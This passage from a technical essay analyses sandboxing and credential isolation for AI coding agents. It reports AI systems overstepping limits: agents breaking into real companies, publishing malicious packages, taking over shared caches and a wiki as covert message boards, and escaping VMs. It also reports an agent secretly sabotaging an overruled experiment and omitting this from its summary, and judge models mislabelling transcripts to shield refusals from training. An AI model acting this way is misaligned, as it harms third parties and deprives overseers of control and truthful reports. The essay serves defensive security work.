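| Tool | What the agent could change or reach | What acted on it outside the sandbox | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | the project's Python program | the Python extension | fixed |
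| Cursor | Git settings | the Git extension | fixed |
| Cursor | a list of commands to run automatically | Cursor itself | fixed |
| Antigravity | a file of editor tasks | the editor | rated hard to exploit |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | the local connection to Docker | Docker, which has wide access to the computer | fixed |

The other two were faults in the rules themselves. A sandbox profile in Antigravity, Google's coding editor, allowed everything it didn't explicitly forbid, and Codex treated a Git command as safe without checking its options. OpenAI fixed the Codex flaw and paid a bounty for it.

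Google downgraded the severity of both Antigravity findings because an attacker must deceive the developer or get her to trust a malicious repository. Google patched neither, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Pillar replies that trusting such a repository is the everyday risk that coding agents introduce. Pillar sells a product for monitoring these handovers, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but its reply is persuasive. An agent can also encounter hostile text in a trusted repository, as the customer's bug report shows, so the developer's decision to trust a repository provides limited protection.

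Vendors can block the agent from editing files known to be dangerous, but a complete list is hard to make. Cursor's rules missed Git settings because Git doesn't require its settings folder to be called ".git". Cohen and colleagues recommend running the helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent where possible. A company could also let the agent work on a separate copy of the project and import only changes that someone has reviewed. Both methods are less convenient for the developer, since her tools may lose access they need or she may have to wait to see the agent's work.

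### Notes for a later session

An agent's saved notes can connect two of its sessions. Suppose the coding agent has no keys on Monday, when it reads the customer's bug report and saves a note that test failures should go to the attacker's diagnostics address. On Tuesday it starts a new session with the cloud key and a network connection, reads the note, and treats it as its own advice. Meta's rule allows an agent to gain new access after restarting with an empty context, but the context isn't empty if the agent reloads its notes.

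A session can also save secrets in its notes for a later session that has a network connection. To prevent this, the program that manages the notes has to record which secrets each note could contain and which untrusted sources could have influenced it. If a session c loads a note, K(c) must include all of those secrets and U(c) all of those sources. A simpler method is to keep separate notes for sessions with different access.

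OpenAI found that its agents' unauthorised communication often began with notes that one agent had left for itself. Other agents discovered the notes and realised they could use the same place to collaborate. On 19 July, agents that ran a different model and had no part in the original attack found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache, and used them to regain administrator rights.

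Training can preserve knowledge even after the shared files are deleted. OpenAI deleted the first message board in July, but it had already trained the prototype during the weeks when the board and the internet route worked. Training had also rewarded agents for improvised communication, which OpenAI thinks probably made using Artifactory this way more obvious to them.

### Rules for what components share

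Each workload should have its own credential, which gives access only to that workload's files. An administrator can then tell which agent made a request and revoke its credential without stopping the other jobs. The service must also refuse changes from anyone who hasn't logged in. Otherwise agents can make changes without a credential, as they did on OpenAI's second message board. Credentials with different names but the same permissions, like Cline's tokens, don't keep workloads separate.

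Workloads that need separation shouldn't share a store that any of them can write to. Giving every sandbox its own cache is safe but wasteful. If 1,000 sandboxes each download the same 500 megabytes of libraries, the total is 500 gigabytes. A shared read-only library collection avoids most of this duplication and keeps the sandboxes separated, as long as a program that no agent controls chooses its contents. Data then flows only from the collection to the sandboxes. However, an agent has to wait when it needs a library that isn't in the collection.

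Agents can leave messages in an ordinary package cache even if they can only download from it, because the cache stores whatever they request. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents requested web pages with invented names, and Artifactory recorded those names in its cache, where other agents could read them. Hiding the list of entries wouldn't completely solve this, because a faster reply can reveal that someone has already requested an item. Each such signal carries about one bit, but a large group of agents can send many.

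Designers should also treat every shared service as part of the sandbox's boundary. If the agent can reach a service with internet access, they should ask what happens when the agent takes over that service. A package service needs to contact only a few registries, so a firewall outside it can block everything else. If OpenAI's agents had met such a firewall after taking control of Artifactory, they would have had to find another flaw or misuse a permitted registry, as in the leaks through approved domains described earlier.

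In the running example, the company can stop the release job from loading libraries out of the shared cache, which adds a few minutes to the job each night. It can't cut the job off from the code repository, because the coding agent has to write to the repository and the release job has to build from it. Instead, the company can split the release job into one part that builds and tests the product without any keys, and another that holds the publishing key and uploads the finished package without running its code. A hijacked coding agent then can't steal the key during the build, but its code still reaches customers if the person reviewing the change misses the problem.

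## How isolation has held up in products and evaluations

Reviewers get less careful when nearly everything they see is fine. When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but had to ask the user before it changed a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to these permission prompts. The 93% approval rate mentioned earlier comes from Anthropic's usage data on them.

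Most requests are probably harmless, and an attentive user would approve those too, so the 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To measure attention, Anthropic would have to insert harmful requests and count how many of them users approve.

Anthropic then added its operating-system sandbox, where most commands run without a prompt, and permission prompts fell by 84%. This is one of the few before-and-after figures for isolation in a real product, but it doesn't show whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully or how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped.

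Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more. They seem to watch the overall direction of the work instead of judging each step. That may be a sensible way to catch an agent that gradually goes wrong, but it does little to prevent a leak that takes only one request.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model approves commands in the user's place. Anthropic reports that the model blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of overeager ones, which go beyond what the user wanted. If 10 commands in 10,000 were overeager, auto mode would stop about eight, miss about two, and block about 40 harmless commands. Anthropic recommends auto mode as an extra layer inside a sandbox.

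### Start-up and loss of visibility

Stronger isolation generally takes longer to start. Claude Code's local sandbox adds little delay, claude.ai has to start a container, and Cowork has to boot a full virtual machine. Anthropic ranks these delays without giving times. For Cowork, reliability seems to have mattered more than speed, since failures at start-up led Anthropic to move the agent loop out of the virtual machine.

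Companies' security teams complained that they couldn't monitor the code Cowork runs. Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to watch for suspicious programs and files. This software can detect that one virtual machine is running, but it can't inspect anything inside the virtual machine, where Cowork's code is confined.

Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't live monitoring. A company that has to show regulators or customers that it monitors every computer might decide not to install Cowork for this reason alone. Anthropic advises anyone building a similar product to discuss this limitation with customers early.

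### Sandboxes that were supposed to be offline

The best-documented failures come from tests of models' hacking skills. In a capture-the-flag test, a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Developers usually run these tests without the filters that block hacking in released products, as OpenAI did for ExploitGym, so the sandbox has to contain a model that is trying to break into things.

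On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Irregular, an outside company, built the tests and helped run them. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

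The first search missed some transcripts. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while collecting material for METR, and the missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

| Model | What it did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | attacked outside organisations after it failed to abort its task | it broke into their systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target | it took credentials and several hundred rows of production data |
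| Claude Mythos 5 | published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software | 15 real systems ran it within about an hour, and Claude used one security company's stolen credentials |
| An internal research model | scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | it stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

These models didn't need to break out of a sandbox because they could already connect to outside systems. The test machines had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data. The stolen secrets belonged to outsiders, and the two organisations Anthropic initially reached hadn't noticed the break-ins.

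After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Claude did the reviewing, which is somewhat concerning. Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. The wider search found that incident but could have missed others. Monitors that block actions during a run caught these behaviours reliably.

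In July, Anthropic described the incidents as mainly operational failures, because Claude kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing the internet was simulated, and that they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic still believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

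That barrier is still necessary with newer models. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict behaviour outside a simulation.

### A test with the internet turned on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar-looking incident with a different cause. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, staff had deliberately given agents internet access so the agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker.

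Between 25 and 28 July, agents went beyond the task 19 times, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. Agents also left messages and reusable accounts on GitHub for agents in other runs, which connected separate runs through a public website.

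No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attacked AISI's own systems, and the sandbox worked as AISI had configured it. The mistake was allowing open internet access, which AISI had judged acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that made the task seem impossible within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs with correct instructions, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

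AISI found the problem because its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They were not monitoring the evaluation itself, and doing so might have caught the agent sooner.

The alert didn't depend on seeing inside the virtual machine, so a company whose EDR software can't inspect Cowork could watch outgoing traffic in the same way. But that would help only with traffic that looks odd. The Cowork upload went to an approved Anthropic address, so it would probably have gone unnoticed.

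AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October. By then it had tightened its internet controls, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. AISI (2026) later stated the principle behind these changes: a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

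Testers can also simulate the entire environment. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), a language model generated the response to every action, so the tested model could not attack any real system. GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. This is about as safe as such a test can be, but a model may behave differently if it suspects it is in a simulation.

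### What Anthropic checked and changed in August

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic paused some tests and used automated monitors to search transcripts of recent internal evaluations. In tests run inside Anthropic's own sandbox tooling, the monitors found no case of a model breaking through to outside resources it wasn't supposed to reach. They found several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

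How reassuring this is depends on how often the models tried to get out. If a sandbox holds in all of n independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about

3 / n

at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 attempts, the limit is 1%. With 30, it is 10%. Anthropic's summary of the review doesn't give n, and an agent that learns from each failure isn't making independent attempts anyway.

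Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow a set of rules, which it also follows itself:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside the environment.
- Testers verify this configuration before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, the model itself tries to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
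- Testers confirm that the task can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a way around it.
- The prompt sets limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that no access exists.
- A live monitor alerts a person and ends the run if the agent goes out of bounds.

The first rule applies the credential broker arrangement to testing. It still leaves one exit, the model API, and Cowork's files left through a connection to that same API. A proxy on that route should therefore allow only calls that run the model and use the tester's own key.

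The check before each evaluation takes little work. For the coding agent, it could be a short script inside the sandbox that tries to open a web page, look up a domain name, and connect to numeric IPv4 and IPv6 addresses. If any attempt succeeds, the harness doesn't start. A script like this would probably have exposed the open connection in Irregular's tests within seconds. It wouldn't have helped AISI, which wanted the connection open, or revealed the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service. Having the model try to escape before the evaluation might have found those flaws.

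### Unintended actions on ordinary websites

The incidents described so far all involved models instructed to hack something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers a wider range of work. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

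Claude had also used URL shortening services, which provide short web addresses that redirect to other addresses, to get around limits in its fetch tool. If a fetcher checks only the address the agent supplies, the agent can use a short address to reach a page the fetcher would otherwise refuse. The fetcher in the split coding agent would need to check every redirect as well as the first address.

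Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic withheld some details and the names of the organisations, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reported two days later in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This went considerably further than the August rules, which had made offline operation the default for hacking tests. The precaution is sensible, but it makes some tests less realistic. A saved copy of a website can show whether an agent finds the right page, but not how the agent would handle a live site that changes or refuses a request. Restricting evaluations also doesn't protect anyone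 from agents that do real work online.

### Which parts failed

Besides the Cowork proxy, Anthropic's engineers cite three flaws reported in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026 as reasons to trust the company's own code less than widely used isolation software. In the simplest, a developer downloaded a repository to review a change, and a settings file in it contained a command to run at start-up. Claude Code ran the command before asking whether the developer trusted the folder, so an attacker could run code without the developer's agreement.

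Other organisations' cases only partly fit Anthropic's conclusion.

| Case | What gave the agent or attacker a way through | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four evaluation incidents | an internet connection left open by mistake | configuration |
| AISI's July test | an internet connection opened on purpose | decision about access |
| Cowork upload | a proxy that checked only the host | custom code |
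| Claude Code start-up flaws | settings that ran before the trust prompt | custom code |
| OpenAI's package service | flaws in a commercial product beside the sandbox | supporting service |
| OpenAI's later tests of its own defences | escapes from hardened virtual machines | isolation technology |

Artifactory, OpenAI's package service, was an established product from an outside vendor, so buying software instead of writing it isn't enough to keep a sandbox isolated. Like Cowork's proxy, Artifactory had to accept requests from a sandbox and pass some of them on to the internet. Isolation that relies on such a component can fail in many more ways than isolation that removes the network connection.

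The last row is the most serious challenge to Anthropic's conclusion. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its new offline training and testing environments. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated.

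OpenAI ran these attacks deliberately, with a lot of computing power, to find weaknesses before resuming training. They show that the good record of isolation software partly reflects how few capable attackers had tried to break it, but they don't show that an ordinary coding agent is likely to escape a virtual machine. In March 2026, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which it called the first benchmark to test systematically whether agents can break out of their sandboxes, so there is no long series of measurements to compare with the experience of individual companies.

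Most companies would probably gain more from checking their configuration than from switching isolation technologies. This may change, because the choice of technology matters more when models can find new flaws in virtual machines.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. These rates are too different in what they measure to show whose sandboxes were safer. AISI counted a wider range of misbehaviour in a small set of difficult runs where the internet was definitely available. Anthropic counted unauthorised access to real systems in a large set of runs where Claude could have obtained internet access, and that set turned out to be incomplete.

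The 481 million transcripts are even less suitable for calculating a rate, because Anthropic deliberately included as much material as possible. To estimate how often isolation fails, a company would have to report how many runs were supposed to be offline, how many of those had a way to reach the network, and how many agents tried to use it.

The number of incidents is misleading too. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* emphasises that the same partner built all four of Anthropic's faulty tests, so they may reflect one configuration problem rather than four independent failures.

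The disclosure dates mostly reflect when companies searched for incidents. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for at least six months, and the earliest of the other three incidents went unnoticed for about three months. For most evaluations, Anthropic had automatically reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the runs had finished. It searched properly only because OpenAI had disclosed an incident. A company that has reported no incidents may therefore have good isolation, or it may not have searched. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern. By late September, AISI could cite incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as well as its own, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation.

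Nearly all these figures come from the organisation whose defences failed. That includes AISI, which is independent of the developers but was reporting on its own incident. Anthropic changed its mind between July and September, which is a good reason to treat early accounts as provisional. Outside review is beginning. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks, and AISI planned a METR review of its incident. Common standards are further off. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to help the industry develop them but doesn't seek to make them compulsory.

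Controlled comparisons are rarer still. Jing's test comes closest, running the same commands with and without a sandbox, but only on a single computer. A company could run a similar test by giving half its coding agents a broker and the other half ordinary environment variables, with decoy keys in both groups. Any use of a decoy key from outside would reveal a leak, so the company could compare the two groups without exposing anything valuable.

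After a phishing exercise in which Claude stole cloud credentials, Anthropic staff shared the successful prompt in a Slack thread to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so staff added a marker string to the thread to help them notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

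## Which harms the separation prevents and which it leaves

That prompt came from the February 2026 exercise in which Claude stole cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The phished employee had received a seemingly ordinary email from a colleague asking for help, with the prompt ready to paste. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so they measure how reliably Claude followed it, not how many employees would fall for the email. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

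Anthropic names two controls that would have worked, one on reading the file with the Amazon keys and one on sending its contents out. Neither depends on knowing what the user wanted.

| Control | Would it have stopped the theft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that looks for planted instructions | no | the user gave the instructions |
| Separate privileged and quarantined models | no | the privileged model receives the user's request directly |
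| Approval prompts | unlikely | the person approving had just chosen to run the prompt |
| Search of outgoing data for keys | probably not | Claude encoded the keys first |
| File boundary around the keys | yes | Claude can't read the file |
| Egress allowlist | yes, unless it covers the attacker's server | the request never arrives |

An allowlist can still let data out, because an attacker can rent storage at an Amazon address that Claude Code's cloud version allows by default. Claude Code's local sandbox also leaves stored credentials readable by default, so a company should restrict both network access and access to credentials.

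### Six harms and three causes

Suppose the company in the running example has adopted the main controls described so far. A broker holds the GitHub token, and a separate program holds the cloud key. A proxy allows connections only to the company's repository and a few read-only sites, and a developer reviews each fix. The table shows what an agent could still do if an attacker injected instructions, if the model pursued the wrong aims, or if someone misled the user.

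| Harm | Injected agent | Misaligned agent | Misled user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | prevented for keys outside the sandbox, since there is nothing to copy | prevented for those keys, but the agent may find others | prevented for those keys, unless the user pastes one in |
| Loss of private data | reduced: the proxy blocks the planted address, but the fix can carry data | reduced less: the agent can look for a permitted route and disguise the data | reduced, until the user attaches more data or opens a new route |
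| Misuse of granted authority during a session | remains: the broker adds the token to the attacker's request too | remains: the agent can choose any permitted operation | remains: the request really is the user's |
| Damage inside the workspace | remains: the task requires write access | remains, and the agent can make the damage hard to notice | remains: the user asked for the change |
| Faulty or sabotaged output that others later trust | remains: the fix can contain the attacker's code | remains: the agent can tailor the change to pass review | remains: the user vouches for the result |
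| Attacks on third parties | reduced: the proxy blocks unlisted targets | reduced: the agent may misuse a listed site or break the proxy | reduced, until the user has the target added to the list |

Separation works best against credential theft because even a clever agent that searches the whole sandbox won't find a key that is kept outside it.

Private data is harder to protect, since the agent has to read it. The agent may also disclose it with good intentions. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from his investors. In one run, the model sent facts from the founder's files to the lawyer handling the company's closure. It later warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop acting. It used the same Slack and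 email access that it needed for its work, so a filter on destinations would have let the messages through. If the model had misread the files, it would have exposed an innocent man's data.

Misuse of granted authority is the confused deputy problem again. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, gives the example of a gym reservation agent whose permissions covered which endpoint it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. A sandbox determines whether an agent can reach a service, and a separate permission system has to determine what it may do there. CoSAI wants every action tied to a particular person, operation, resource and condition, with permissions that only narrow as one agent delegates to another. For the coding agent, that could mean a token that can open a pull request for this issue but can't close other people's pull requests.

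Anthropic accepts that a compromised agent in Cowork can damage the folder the user has shared, and tries to confine the damage to that folder. Users can share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The last option stops a planted command to delete everything, but an agent with write access can presumably still overwrite files with nonsense, in which case only a backup the agent can't reach helps. The software must also follow any links in a path before it checks whether the path is allowed. Otherwise, a link inside the shared folder could lead the agent to a file outside it.

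### Sabotage that never leaves the sandbox

An agent can do serious harm without leaking anything if people rely on its work. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro was a research agent at a fictional AI project and had objected to an experiment that would remove some of a model's internal representations. The project lead overruled it. Gemini then found that the training program would load a file from a cache without checking it against the approved version, and put a file of zeros there. The experiment ran for three hours, removed nothing and reported success. Gemini left the swap out of its summary and admitted it only when the lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved data.

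Gemini secretly changed the work in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 did so once in 20, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, and 12 of Gemini's 20 transcripts included remarks that it might be in a test, so these rates don't predict how often it would happen in real work. The mechanism is still realistic, because the experiment needed no secret or network access and the agent had permission to write to the cache. A hash check like the one Jing added for approved scripts would have caught the file of zeros, but not everything, because in other runs Gemini rewrote the training script and invented the expected measurements.

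Users can cause this harm too. The fictional founder asked the agent to tidy a list of the company's assets by removing the line that showed his payment. GPT-5.5 altered records in this way in 13 of 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 in all 20 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. The founder was dishonest, but an employee who believed his explanation could have passed on the same request in good faith.

A company might ask another model to check the agent's output. Lynch and colleagues tested models as judges on transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the AI had followed its instructions. The right answer was always no. When the prompt said a "no" would be used to train the refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases. That fell to 27.8% when the prompt left out the consequence, and to 16.7% when the prompt reversed it. With a stricter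 definition of following instructions, the rate was 6.7%, mainly because the model usually declined to give a label. The transcripts concerned values that Claude models tend to defend, so the figures may not apply to ordinary code review. Still, it seems wise not to tell a reviewing model the consequences of its verdict.

On a developer's computer, the program that trusts the agent's output may be an editor. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) applies Pillar Security's findings about shared project files to schools, where students may use coding agents on school devices.

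Some attacks on third parties don't require a break-in. Lynch and colleagues describe a real case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, rejected a change from an autonomous agent running on OpenClaw. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Moody, writing for Techdirt, describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board. Some of them posed as its administrator by using a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "e". The coding agent's proxy would block both attacks, because neither a blog nor a wiki is on its list of allowed sites. But an agent that handles a company's publicity needs to publish, so it could still post a personal attack with every control in place.

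### Leaks that nobody planned

Researchers at the security company Glow discovered the 13,000 internal screenshots that coding agents published on GitHub. According to Heaton, Glow reproduced the leak in a lab and recorded the agent reasoning that it had no other way to show reviewers the pictures. Companies' tools for catching leaked passwords read text, so they don't look inside a screenshot of an administration page.

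A proxy rule that lets the agent write only to the company's existing repositories would have stopped these uploads, because each one went to a new repository. The developer would then have had to attach the pictures by hand. An injection filter wouldn't have helped, since nobody had injected anything, and neither would a broker if the developer's token could create repositories.

InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports a leak found by the security company Apiiro. When a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about an action, the program records the approval in a settings file in the project. Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public repositories, and another 1,160 in the repositories' history, shared settings and saved chats. The approved commands probably contained the secrets, which became public when someone published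 the project with the settings file included. A broker would have prevented much of this even if nobody had foreseen it, because the commands saved in the file would have contained placeholders instead of secrets.

An agent may also gather secrets just because it can't find something it needs. In *'I leaked secrets'*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file, read all the environment variables on the computer instead, and exposed working passwords.

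### A planted script and an agent that searches

An attacker who plants an instruction usually can't see the sandbox, so he has to guess which secrets it contains and which hosts the proxy allows. If the proxy blocks his diagnostics address, a simple script has no fallback.

A capable misaligned agent sees the error message and can try something else. Suppose there are 50 possible routes out of a sandbox, and each has an independent 2% chance of being open. A script that tries one route succeeds 2% of the time. An agent that tries all of them finds at least one opening with probability

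1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

The numbers are invented, and real gaps aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a boundary that has stopped many scripted attacks may not stop an attack that searches for gaps.

Willison saw this kind of persistence in a harmless task. He asked Claude Fable 5 to test a program for running small virtual machines, but Anthropic's cloud environment lacked the hardware support the program needed. Claude wrote a temporary job for GitHub Actions, ran the tests on GitHub's machines and collected the results. Willison found this creative, but at a company that relies on its sandbox, the same steps would move the agent's code to a machine with different network rules, through a repository the agent is supposed to use. To prevent this, the company's proxy would have to reject changes to the files that define automated jobs, or someone would have to approve the jobs before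 they run.

A searching agent can also collect credentials that its operator never gave it. In the Hugging Face attack, agents used keys they had found in public data. A broker can't protect keys that other people have left online, but blocking the agent's internet access can keep the agent from reaching them.

A misaligned agent may also hide what it is doing. Before Gemini swapped the file in the simulation, it reasoned that cancelling the experiment would alert the team, who would restart it.

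Prompt injection and misalignment overlap, because an attacker can inject an instruction to keep trying other routes and so use the model's own skill. An attacker who can also send commands into the sandbox, as BeyondTrust did through DNS lookups, can adjust the plan while learning about the sandbox. Designers should therefore expect the agent to search for other routes in both cases. But designs that keep untrusted text away from the privileged model help only against injection, because a misaligned privileged model can write a harmful plan without reading anything hostile.

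### What the model's own resistance adds

Training and filters lower the chance that an agent is compromised, and separation limits what happens afterwards. For a given attack,

P(leak) = P(compromise) × P(a way out is found, given compromise).

If an injection works 5% of the time and a compromised agent gets data out 2% of the time, the attacker succeeds in one attempt in 1,000. Halving either rate halves the chance of a leak. But if the same trick defeats both defences, the chance that a compromised agent gets data out is close to 100%, and the separation adds little protection.

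The first factor depends heavily on the cause. The injection rates given earlier for Claude Opus 4.7, roughly 0.1% for one attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive ones, come from the Agent Red Teaming benchmark by the company Gray Swan. In the phishing exercise, where the request came from the user, Claude complied 96% of the time. We can infer almost nothing about the other two columns of the harm table from resistance to planted instructions.

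The two benchmark figures are also hard to reconcile at first. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

Adaptive attackers learn from their failures, so one would expect them to do better than blind repetition, not worse. Rounding could explain the whole gap, since "roughly 0.1%" might be 0.055%, which gives 5.4% after 100 independent attempts.

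Another possibility is that some test scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose the attack can work in only 8% of them, and that each attempt there has a 1.25% chance of success. The average success rate for one attempt is then 0.1% (0.08 × 1.25%), but after 100 attempts the attack has succeeded in only about 5.7% of all scenarios, because most of the extra attempts go to scenarios where no attempt can succeed. The two figures may also come from different sets of attacks. So the gap doesn't show that adapting is useless, or that the model becomes more resistant as an attack goes on.

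These explanations imply very different risks from an attacker who keeps trying. With a uniform success rate of 0.055%, he would have a 42% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. In the uneven case, his chance would never exceed 8%, however many attempts he made. The difference matters to a company whose customers can submit any number of bug reports, but the two published numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

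Comparable figures for newer models are scarce. The near-zero rates for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 mentioned earlier come from AgentDojo, whose attacks don't adapt. In August 2026, Johann Rehberger, who had found the upload flaw in claude.ai, published an attack on Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. Willison reports that Rehberger claims it works 80% of the time. Claude downloads and unpacks an archive that contains a file named struct.py, then runs code that uses Python's standard base64 module. That module imports the standard struct module, but Python loads the attacker's file instead.

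The 80% and 0.1% figures aren't comparable because Rehberger developed one attack against a whole product, while the benchmark averages many attacks on a model. A reader pointed out to Willison that Claude never follows a planted instruction in this attack, so a test of prompt injection might not include it. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Rehberger advises running unattended agents in a container, virtual machine or operating-system sandbox, restricting outbound network traffic, monitoring the agents and keeping credentials away from them.

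### Whether isolation can hold a very capable agent

The break-ins of summer 2026 divided security specialists, with one group blaming careless engineering. Joshua Saxe told ChinaTalk that basic, known practices would have stopped them, though he limited this claim to AI's abilities at the time or perhaps three months earlier. Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, thinks a freely downloadable 2025 model with the right tools could have broken out of OpenAI's sandbox and attacked most networks.

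The details largely support them. Martin Alderson describes two mistakes in the confinement of another set of OpenAI agents. The proxy blocked POST requests on the assumption that this would stop agents from writing to the internet, and its allowlist included all of Microsoft's cloud storage, where any customer can rent space. In The Stack, a security specialist named Keirstead asks why OpenAI hadn't made egress impossible. He suggests that agents should request packages from a person or another agent outside, who would place them in a read-only location. OpenAI didn't answer The Stack's questions about its sandboxing.

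Others doubt that better conventional engineering will be enough. The security company Trail of Bits tested whether GPT-5.6-Cyber could escape from a virtual machine. Its researcher, quoted in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026), had expected the model to succeed, and said that how often and how it did so "removed all doubt". The researcher concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain an agent with modern hacking skills, and that even a harmless feature such as a display gives the agent more to attack. OpenAI's tests of hardened virtual machines, described earlier, suggest a similar conclusion.

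In September, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, took up the question in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026). He presents himself mostly as a referee of other people's arguments, and the incidents he lists provide evidence for both sides. OpenAI's agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, which faster patching would not have closed. But OpenAI then rebuilt the package service without fixing a flaw in its operating system that had been public for weeks. Green also reports that OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning of its latest internal model in September, after an agent used name lookups to reach an outside chatbot. That route was well known, and a filter could have closed it.

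Green's most original argument is that an attack could spread between agents even if their sandboxes work perfectly. He asks readers to imagine the notes that OpenAI's agents left in their package cache travelling instead by email, Slack or WhatsApp between personal assistants such as Meta's Muse (described in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha, 2026). The result would be a worm, an attack that spreads by itself as each agent reads a malicious message, obeys it and sends it to the next. OpenAI's alignment researchers have shown that models will pass on such messages, although Green knew of no case outside tests.

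Separating secrets from egress wouldn't stop this, because each assistant could keep its owner's secrets safe and still forward the message. If each hijacked agent sends the message to m others and a share p of them obey, the worm grows only when

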